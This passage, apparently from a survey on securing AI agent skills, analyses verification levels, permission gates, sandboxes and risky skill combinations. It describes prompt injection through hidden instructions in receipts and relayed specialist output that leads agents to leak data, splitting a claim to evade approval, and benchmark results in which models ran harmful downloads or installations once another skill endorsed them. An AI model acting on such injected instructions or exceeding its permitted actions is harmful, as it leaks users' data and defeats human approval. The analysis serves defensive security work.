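A skill can stay within its permissions and still do harm, especially if it is allowed to pay out money. Metere therefore makes human approval depend on how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. Each skill has a signed manifest that lists its permissions and verification level. The permissions are more specific than SkillFortify's and can be limited to a single server, a single folder, or an amount of money. A company could let `convert-currency` read the receipts folder but not the rest of the home folder.

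Actions that the harness can undo, such as buffered file changes, need no approval. For irreversible ones, such as payments and emails, the rules are:

| Level | What someone has done | When a person must approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Always |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared permissions | Only outside the declared permissions |
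| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | Only outside the declared permissions |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill stays within its declared permissions | Only outside the declared permissions |

The paper is inconsistent about actions outside the declared permissions. In one passage, the harness refuses them outright, but in another, a person can approve them.

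Approval requirements relax most at the declared level. If the expense-claims agent posts 500 claims a day, an unverified `post-to-ledger` needs 500 approvals. Once a reviewer has signed the declaration, the skill needs none, so testing or proof can't reduce the number further. A company might reasonably want stronger evidence than one person's review before it stops checking payments. It could also declare only payments of up to, say, 100 euros, so that larger ones fall outside the skill's permissions.

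The test for the third level is also weaker than its name suggests. Several agents run for a number of rounds with instructions to delete and alter files. A program then compares the changes that happened with the changes that the harness recorded as approved and completed. The skill passes if both sets contain the same actions on the same targets. This comparison catches actions that bypassed the harness, false entries in the log, and changes to the wrong file.

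But a skill that deletes files can also pass if it has permission and the log contains every deletion. The comparison mainly tests the harness's record-keeping. It ignores content, so a skill that posts the wrong amount to the right account passes.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison raised no false alarms and found every planted fault, as expected, because each fault was a mismatch between D and S. A harder trial used 4,816 attacks written by ten language models. Metere's open-source harness, enclawed, blocked 76.3% of them and no legitimate requests. Metere counts the attacks it missed as failed, and reports that enclawed caught every real one. But the failed attacks include those whose action and target looked harmless to the check, which may be the kind it can't detect.

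The scheme also makes skills harder to replace. The harness loads and checks all skills before the session begins, so a new skill requires a restart, whereas systems like Logos allow skills to be replaced during a session. The harness also rejects an older version once it has seen a newer one, which stops attackers from bringing back a flawed version. But to undo a bad update, a company would have to sign the old files again under a higher version number.

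### A fixed text and a variable model

The formal level was only a goal in that paper, because it is hard to prove what a skill's written instructions will do. Metere treats a script as a fixed program whose possible effects software can work out in advance. The text of SKILL.md is also fixed, but its effect depends on the model, the rest of the context and chance, so even the same model may apply an instruction differently on two runs.

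Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, avoids the problem by assuming that the model may request any action at all. The method has three layers:

1. **Script analysis.** A program works out everything that the skill's scripts could do and checks that the declared permissions cover it. If a script builds and runs new code as it goes, the analysis assumes that it could do anything, so the skill fails.
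2. **A gate for the model's calls.** The harness accepts a call e only if cap(e) ∈ D, where cap(e) is the permission that the call needs and D is now the set of declared permissions.
3. **A search for gaps in the log.** A program looks for any sequence of up to K calls that could change something without a matching record of an approved action.

In the paper's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares access to one website and permission to read a cache folder. The script analysis shows that the script also writes to the cache, so the operator must add write permission or change the script. An honest author can easily make this mistake by changing a script without updating its declaration, so the check is useful even without an attacker.

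The three layers establish less about the skill itself than the word "formal" implies. The gate is part of the harness and works the same way for every skill. Only the script analysis examines a particular skill's contents, and many skills contain only instructions. Such a skill could reach the formal level without anyone proving anything about its instructions. If the SKILL.md of `convert-currency` contained an instruction to include the employee's name in every exchange-rate request, all three layers could still pass, because the skill is allowed to contact the exchange-rate server.

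The central theorem is also slightly too strong. It states that every permission in the record of a session is a declared one, and the paper's definition counts refused requests. But a model can always request an undeclared payment, and the request appears in the record even though the gate refuses it. The argument does support the weaker claim that no undeclared action runs, which is the part that matters for safety.

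Metere also makes a more misleading claim, that a hijacked model can leak at most log<sub>2</sub>(|D| + 1) bits per call, where |D| is the number of declared permissions. With three permissions, that would be 2 bits, less than a single letter. But the formula counts only which permission the model uses and leaves out the arguments, which can contain a whole receipt in a single request to an approved server.

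The published software also uses simpler methods than the theorems assume. It searches scripts with text patterns, which can miss operations that a full analysis would find. It looks for gaps in the log by listing every possible sequence of calls, which Metere considers practical for about 8 calls. The paper's example covers 100 calls, and with three permissions there are 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, possible sequences, so the software would need one of the stronger solvers that Metere offers as an option. Nobody has yet shown that the complete method works on a large set of real skills.

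If a proof fails when the harness rechecks it, the harness can still accept the skill at the declared level. That level requires no more human approvals than the formal level, so the failure may make little difference in practice.

### Which parts allow proof today

Some parts of a skill are much easier to check than others:

| Part | What a program can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files and publisher | They match a recorded hash and a signature | No information about behaviour |
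| Arguments of a call | They have the right form | The values may be wrong |
| Choice of versions | It meets all declared requirements | Declarations may be false or missing |
| Scripts | They need no undeclared permissions | The analysis must cover everything the code can do |
| Instructions | They are present and unchanged | No proof of how a model will apply them |

Checks on execution graphs can add that the skills run in the right order, but not that each one does its job.

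How much can be proved about a script depends on how it is written. A short conversion script with one fixed web address is a good candidate for proof. A script that starts other programs is much harder, because the analysis has to include those programs too. Authors can make proof easier by keeping scripts small and avoiding scripts that build commands at runtime.

### Limiting actions as they happen

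Enforcement doesn't require predicting what the model will do, because a permission check only has to cover the action the agent is requesting now, while a proof has to cover every possible run in advance. Suppose a receipt contains malicious instructions that cause the model to try to send the ledger password to an unknown server while using `convert-currency`. If the harness allows the skill to contact only the exchange-rate server, the connection fails, regardless of why the model requested it.

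This works only if three conditions hold. The first is that all actions pass through the check. A gate on the model's calls can approve the start of a script but can't check what the script does afterwards, so the script has to run in a sandbox, which limits the files and servers it can reach. The sandbox doesn't apply the permissions the company approved for a skill unless someone configures it with them, so the gate and the sandbox complement each other.

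The harness must also know which skill's limits apply. If `convert-currency` and `post-to-ledger` share a context, a request to post a claim could come from the text of either. Running each skill in a separate session with its own permissions makes this clear. SkillFortify's design would also prevent a skill from passing on permissions it doesn't have when it hands work to another, but Bhardwaj hasn't built this part yet.

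Finally, the limits have to be narrow. A sandbox that allows access to the whole home folder and the whole internet stops very little. Permission to run any shell command is almost as broad, unless the sandbox also restricts what those commands can reach. Even narrow limits leave some risk. With access to only one server and one folder, `convert-currency` could still return a wrong rate or send receipts to that server.

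Proof may be most useful for the software that enforces limits on skills. Metere points to Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, whose evaluator has a formal proof of correctness. A single proof covers every decision the evaluator makes, whatever the skill or model. That seems a better use of effort than separate proofs for thousands of skills that keep changing, although someone still has to write correct rules.

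### What narrow limits cost

Skill authors have little reason to declare narrow permissions. A skill that declares every permission passes SkillFortify's comparison of inferred and declared permissions and Metere's script analysis, since neither penalises unused permissions. Declarations can also be incomplete, as Pandey and colleagues found for most of the listings that declared any tools. A company therefore can't simply adopt the author's declaration as its policy.

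Asking a person to approve every risky action creates its own problems. Metere argues that people under pressure approve every request without reading it, which is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements. Spending 20 seconds on each of 500 claims a day would take nearly three hours, and a two-second check is unlikely to catch a misread amount. Without data on how often people catch bad requests, nobody can tell how much safety these approvals add or how many are too many.

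Strict limits can also stop an agent from doing its job, as safeguards did in 12 of the incidents that Shaikh and colleagues recorded. But restricting what the model decides doesn't have to reduce performance. Peilivanidis tested Skillware with 23 models and reports that small models using it did better on complex tasks than leading models without it, and used up to 84.8% fewer tokens. However, Peilivanidis developed Skillware, and the test compared agents that had ready-made code with agents that didn't, so it doesn't show what the contracts and restrictions add.

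### Who uses these measures

Platforms differ in which safeguards they have adopted. According to Bhardwaj, OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, required no signature, review or declaration of permissions in February 2026. Anthropic moderated its own skill collection, but no formal permission model limited what those skills could do when they ran. MCP servers declared the types of their inputs and outputs but not the permissions they needed. ClawHub has since added scanners, and other registries may have introduced signing.

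Pinning is more common. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all offer it for plugins, though Plugin4Shell showed that it didn't always work. A separate tool, MCPShield, records hashes of MCP server configurations in a lockfile.

Declared permissions are the least developed of the three. The Agent Skills format offers only the experimental `allowed-tools` field. Enclawed uses signed manifests and refuses undeclared calls, and Skillware requires contracts and tests before it admits a skill to its registry. Both projects are small compared with the main registries. Google Cloud's sandbox for bundled scripts enforces limits from outside the skill.

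A company that wants narrow limits today must therefore set most of them itself. For `convert-currency`, it could keep a reviewed copy with its hash, run the skill in a separate session without the ledger credentials, and block every connection except the one to the exchange-rate server. None of this requires a new skill format or a proof about the model.

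## Can skills that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Two skills can each stay within their permissions and still leak private data when one agent uses both. Reviewing each skill separately can't rule this out, because the leak depends on what passes between the two. How often this does real harm is less clear, since most of the evidence comes from counts of risky pairs and experiments in simulated environments.

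In the expense-claims agent, suppose `read-receipt` may read the receipts folder but can't contact any server, and `convert-currency` may contact servers but can't read files. A leak could then happen in three steps:

1. `read-receipt` reads a hotel bill, and its text, including the employee's name, enters the agent's context.
2. The model writes a request for an exchange rate and includes some of that text, either by mistake or because of a hidden instruction in the bill.
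3. `convert-currency` sends the request to an outside server.

Each skill has used only its own permissions, Cap(s<sub>1</sub>) or Cap(s<sub>2</sub>). The company allows a set of permissions A. If Cap(s<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ A and Cap(s<sub>2</sub>) ⊆ A, then Cap(s<sub>1</sub>) ∪ Cap(s<sub>2</sub>) ⊆ A, so the pair also stays within the allowed permissions. However, A contains no rule about where data may go.

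The company could instead forbid the combination F = {read files, contact servers}. Each skill passes this rule alone because neither has both permissions, but the pair breaks it because F ⊆ Cap(s<sub>1</sub>) ∪ Cap(s<sub>2</sub>). If `convert-currency` may contact only the exchange-rate server, the data still leaks, but only to that server's operator.

This problem predates agent skills. In 1988 McCullough showed that two systems that don't leak secrets on their own can leak them when connected. Researchers later searched millions of pairs of Android apps for similar leaks.

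### How common are risky pairs?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for such pairs on ClawHub. Their program searched 1,520 skills for eight kinds of permission and compared the results with ten forbidden combinations, including F. By this test, 869 skills had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) had a forbidden combination when the two skills were taken together. Of these flagged pairs, 71.6% combined file reading with network access, as in the example.

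Most of these alarms are false. The program searches for text patterns, so it may conclude that a skill has network access because the skill's documentation mentions an upload. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 alarms, 20 for each combination. After weighting for how common each combination is, 18.2% were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Only 2 of the 20 alarms for file reading with network access were real risks.

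The researchers estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. The estimate assumes that when a pair matches several combinations, those matches are either all real or all false. It also depends on the judgment of one reviewer, who saw the models' verdicts first.

At a rate of 4%, someone who installed 20 of the 651 skills at random would have about eight risky pairs out of 190 on average. But if someone picked five skills from all 1,520, there would be a 99% chance that at least one had a forbidden combination by itself. Checking pairs therefore helps most where a company already screens single skills strictly.

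### Do agents act on these combinations?

A risky pair of skills only gives an agent the opportunity to do harm. Wang and colleagues gave models pairs of skills that together let an agent download and run a program, and directly asked the models to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and tried to run the program in 36 of them. In a smaller test with nine trials per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused, while Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never tried to run the program.

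The skills don't seem to have caused this behaviour. In a control with six other models, the request stayed the same and only the installed skills changed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair and 11 of 18 with the risky pair. This control covered only the models' replies, and it may not apply to Haiku. It also doesn't test the leak in the example, where the user asks for nothing harmful.

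### When one skill's output affects the use of another

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested requests that were less direct. They gave a single agent simulated skills and counted a trial as harmful only if the simulated environment changed. There were three tests:

- **Finding and acting.** One skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and another can change it. A trial counts if the agent changes the target that the first skill found. There were 150 cases.
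- **Endorsement.** A skill that reviews security vouches for a harmful installation. Each model had 401 trials with the endorsement and 401 without.
- **Advice mistaken for approval.** The agent decides on risky requests after reading unrelated text, related text, or advice from another skill that stops short of approval. There were 118 cases.

The table shows the harmful outcomes for the five models that took all three tests.

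| Model | Finding and acting, both skills | Installation after endorsement | Risky approvals, unrelated text → advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |

In the first test, nine models made the mistake an average of 33.6% of the time with both skills, 1.4% with only the acting skill and 0% with only the finding skill. The low single-skill rates are weak evidence, because one skill is unlikely to be able to both find a target and change it. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 never made this mistake, but it carried out the harmful installation every time another skill endorsed it. A model that resists one kind of risk may therefore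 be highly vulnerable to another.

The endorsement test has the clearest result. Harmful installations rose from an average of 1.1% without an endorsement to 83.9% with one. If a company's agent uses a skill to review updates, a wrong verdict on a new version of `convert-currency` could do more harm than having no review. But agents must rely on reviews to some extent to benefit from honest ones. The main comparison included only favourable reviews, so it doesn't show whether the models weighed the endorsement at all.

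In the third test, the rate of risky approvals, averaged over ten models, rose from 15.7% with unrelated text to 34.0% with another skill's advice. Related text without such advice raised it to 27.0%. Combining skills therefore accounts for only about 7 points of the 18-point increase, and the rest comes from giving the model relevant background.

### Hostile output from a specialist

A specialist can pass on an attack without having any dangerous permissions itself. Suppose a forged receipt contains a hidden instruction, and the receipt specialist repeats it in its answer. The specialist can't post to the ledger, but if the orchestrator follows the instruction, it uses its own permissions, which may allow posting. The orchestrator also hasn't seen the receipt, so it may not be able to tell where the instruction came from.

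The evidence on this is indirect. The endorsement test is similar in that the agent relies on a statement it hasn't checked, but it involved only one agent. Orchestrators also often pass on specialists' honest mistakes, so they can't be relied on to catch planted ones.

A company might add a second agent to check the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often two agents fail together, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed.

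In related tests, agents sharing a model failed on about 39% of tasks. If two such agents failed independently, both would fail on about 15% (0.39²). With the measured overlap, both would fail on about 37%, so the second agent would catch few of the first one's failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor had no clear further effect. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, but text that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another.

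### Conflicting instructions and divided tasks

Skills can also contradict each other. `post-to-ledger` might require a person to approve any claim above 100 euros, while a new skill for urgent claims requires the agent to post them immediately. Each rule could be sensible alone, and the Agent Skills format doesn't specify which takes priority. Bland descriptions made conflicts far more common in the SkillSeam test, but the test didn't measure harm.

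A harmful task can also consist of harmless parts. Suppose someone splits a 300-euro claim into four claims of 75 euros. Each claim is below the approval limit and each skill works correctly, but the split avoids the approval that the full claim would need. Xie and colleagues cite Semantic Intent Fragmentation, a 2026 attack on multi-agent systems in which harmless subtasks add up to a plan that breaks the rules. Their own benchmark doesn't cover this kind of attack.

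They do give a formula for how risk could grow with the number of possible sequences of skills:

R = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>,

where N is the number of sequences and r the average chance that one of them is used and causes harm. With 20 skills, there are 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. If r were 0.01% for both, R would be about 4% for pairs and 50% for triples. Agents probably use most of the triples less often than the pairs, so r should be lower for triples, and the formula treats the sequences as independent. The example shows why checking all pairs isn't enough, but it isn't a forecast.

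### Checking the whole set before installation

The remedy that needs the least computation is to check a new skill's permissions together with those of the skills already installed. Wang and colleagues propose a checker that blocks the installation if the new skill would create a critical combination and warns the user if it would create a less serious one. The check takes under a millisecond, but it can make the agent significantly less useful.

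For example, if the company first installs `read-receipt` in its expense-claims agent, adding `convert-currency` triggers a warning. The checker then blocks `post-to-ledger` because that skill needs both a password and network access, a combination the checker classes as possible credential theft. The company would have to override the checker to use its own accounting skill.

The checker also reports a combination only when it is new to the set. Once the user has accepted file reading together with network access, adding another skill that creates the same combination triggers no warning, even if that skill contacts a far less trustworthy server. A second mode lists the risky pairs one by one, but about four in five of its alarms would be false if the audit's result holds.

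### Following the data

A more precise remedy lets each skill keep its permissions but limits where each piece of data may go. Wang and colleagues point to a method in which every value carries a set of permitted uses. If z is computed from x and y, it keeps only the uses that both allow:

B(z) = B(x) ∩ B(y).

Suppose the text of a receipt may go only to the ledger and the employee. The currency and date come from that text, so the same limits apply to them, and `convert-currency` can't send them to the exchange-rate server to request a rate unless someone adds an exception for those two fields. The agent can't do its work with too few exceptions, but each one adds another way for data to leak.

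Language models make this harder because anything a model writes after reading a receipt may depend on the employee's name, even if the name doesn't appear. Software that tracks the data must either treat all later text as private, which blocks much legitimate work, or try to identify which parts are safe and sometimes get it wrong.

The researchers also suggest asking the user when data passes from a skill that reads files to an unrelated one with network access. They didn't measure how much this would interrupt users. If the company processes 500 claims a day and 10% are in foreign currencies, `convert-currency` alone would lead to 50 questions a day.

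### Separate contexts and permissions

Running each skill in a separate context avoids the need to track what the model has read. `read-receipt` could run in its own session and return named fields, and the harness would then give `convert-currency` only the amount, currency and date. `convert-currency` can't send the employee's name because the name never enters its session. The harness also has to check the format of each field, because a manipulated `read-receipt` could otherwise put the name in the currency field.

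Shanghooshabad proposes typed workflows that follow this idea, since each can read only the fields passed to it. If the company instead grants tools to a workflow as a whole, a prompt injection in one step can reach all of those tools. The worked example is an invented financial workflow, so it explains the design but doesn't show how well the design resists attacks.

Fresh contexts alone aren't enough. In MetaSkill, for example, `convert-currency` could still read a receipt in the shared folder.

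Separation also takes more time and tokens, about twice as much of each in Li's small comparison of the two designs. The later skills lose information that might have helped. If `classify-expense` receives only the merchant's name, it may not be able to tell a hotel room from a meal at the hotel's restaurant. The company could separate only the skills that contact outside servers and let the others share a context.

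### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Agent Behavioral Contracts specify what an agent must do and when several agents can work together safely. A contract lists conditions that must hold at the start, rules that must hold throughout, and limits on what the agent may do. Breaking a hard rule breaches the contract at once, but an agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps.

Bhardwaj and colleagues state four conditions under which agent 1 can hand work to agent 2. Here Pre and Post stand for the conditions before and after an agent's work, and H is a rule about the hand-off:

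- **Compatible interfaces:** Type(Post<sub>1</sub>) ⊆ Type(Pre<sub>2</sub>). Agent 2 can accept the type of result that agent 1 produces.
- **Met assumptions:** Post<sub>1</sub> ∧ H ⇒ Pre<sub>2</sub>. Agent 1's result and the hand-off rule together guarantee what agent 2 needs.
- **Consistent limits:** Allowed<sub>1</sub> ∩ Prohibited<sub>2</sub> = ∅. Agent 1 may not do anything that agent 2's contract forbids.
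- **Safe recovery:** If agent 1 breaks a soft rule and recovers, the resulting state still satisfies Pre<sub>2</sub>.

These conditions protect only what the contracts mention. All four could hold while the employee's name leaks, unless H forbids passing it on. The third condition would detect the conflict over approvals for urgent claims, but taken literally, it would also reject a sensible version of the expense-claims agent. If the contract for `convert-currency` explicitly prohibits reading files and the one for `read-receipt` allows it, the two fail the condition, even though these separate limits make the design safer.

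To estimate how often the whole system works, the original framework also assumes independence:

P(E<sub>2</sub> | E<sub>1</sub> ∩ E<sub>H</sub>) = P(E<sub>2</sub> | E<sub>H</sub>),

where E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> mean that the agents keep their contracts, and E<sub>H</sub> that the hand-off rule holds. The chance that both agents succeed is then at least p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>H</sub>. For two agents at 95% and a hand-off at 99%, that is about 89%.

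The 18,000-task test contradicts the assumption that agents fail independently. If every agent in a chain must succeed and the agents tend to fail together, multiplying their success rates underestimates the chain's reliability, which is a cautious error. If one agent is supposed to catch another's failures, assuming independence overestimates reliability, which can be dangerous.

Dropping the assumption leaves a guaranteed minimum of

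max(0, p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>m</sub> − (m − 1))

for m agents that must all succeed. Four agents at 95% each have a minimum of 80%, close to the 81% that independence would give. At 75% each, the minimum is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often groups of agents succeed on the same tasks and calculate the lowest success rate compatible with the results. In one four-stage system, data on single agents and pairs guaranteed 24.6%, and adding data on groups of three raised this to 41.2%.

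This guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the measured ones, but an attacker can choose unusual tasks. It also doesn't carry over to a different model, mix of tasks or arrangement of agents. A company that often replaces skills would probably have to repeat the measurements each time. That is likely to take longer than the checks during a run, which take under 10 milliseconds per action for contracts with fewer than 100 rules and agents with fewer than 50 kinds of action.

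A rule has to cover several actions to detect the divided 300-euro claim. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. For example, a contract can require the agent to keep its refunds within any valid limit that a policy service supplies. The company would also need to record each employee's running total, or every 75-euro claim would still look acceptable. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a similar approach, Policies on Paths, and argues that contracts for individual agents become insufficient in some groups of people and agents.

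### The case for modular agents

One large program that read receipts and requested exchange rates would also need access to both files and the network, so the path from the receipt to the server would exist even without separate skills. Dividing the program into skills creates a boundary where the company can inspect or block what passes. Modularity adds risk when different people write and review the parts and nobody checks the whole, or when users trust the entire agent because one of its skills was approved.

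The best evidence for small parts is about how well they can be inspected. The scanner that Ou and colleagues built had F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.97 on three test sets, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. But it examines one package at a time and doesn't cover behaviour that appears only at runtime, so these results don't apply to harmful combinations.

Small parts are also easier to remove. *Dynamic Agent Skills* treats pruning and rollback as normal maintenance of a skill library. If `convert-currency` starts sending out names, the company can remove it and keep the other three skills, although copies of its instructions and any data it has sent will remain. The survey also cites research showing that skill files can become a highly trusted channel for prompt injection, so keeping instructions in separate files doesn't by itself limit their influence.

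The argument for confinement is strong in principle but has less experimental support. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues compared a modular agent with a single program that had the same permissions, or measured how much separate contexts would reduce the harm. Their results do show why the boundaries between skills need enforcement. When four skills share one context and one set of permissions, people can maintain them separately, but the model can still carry data and instructions from any one of them to the others.
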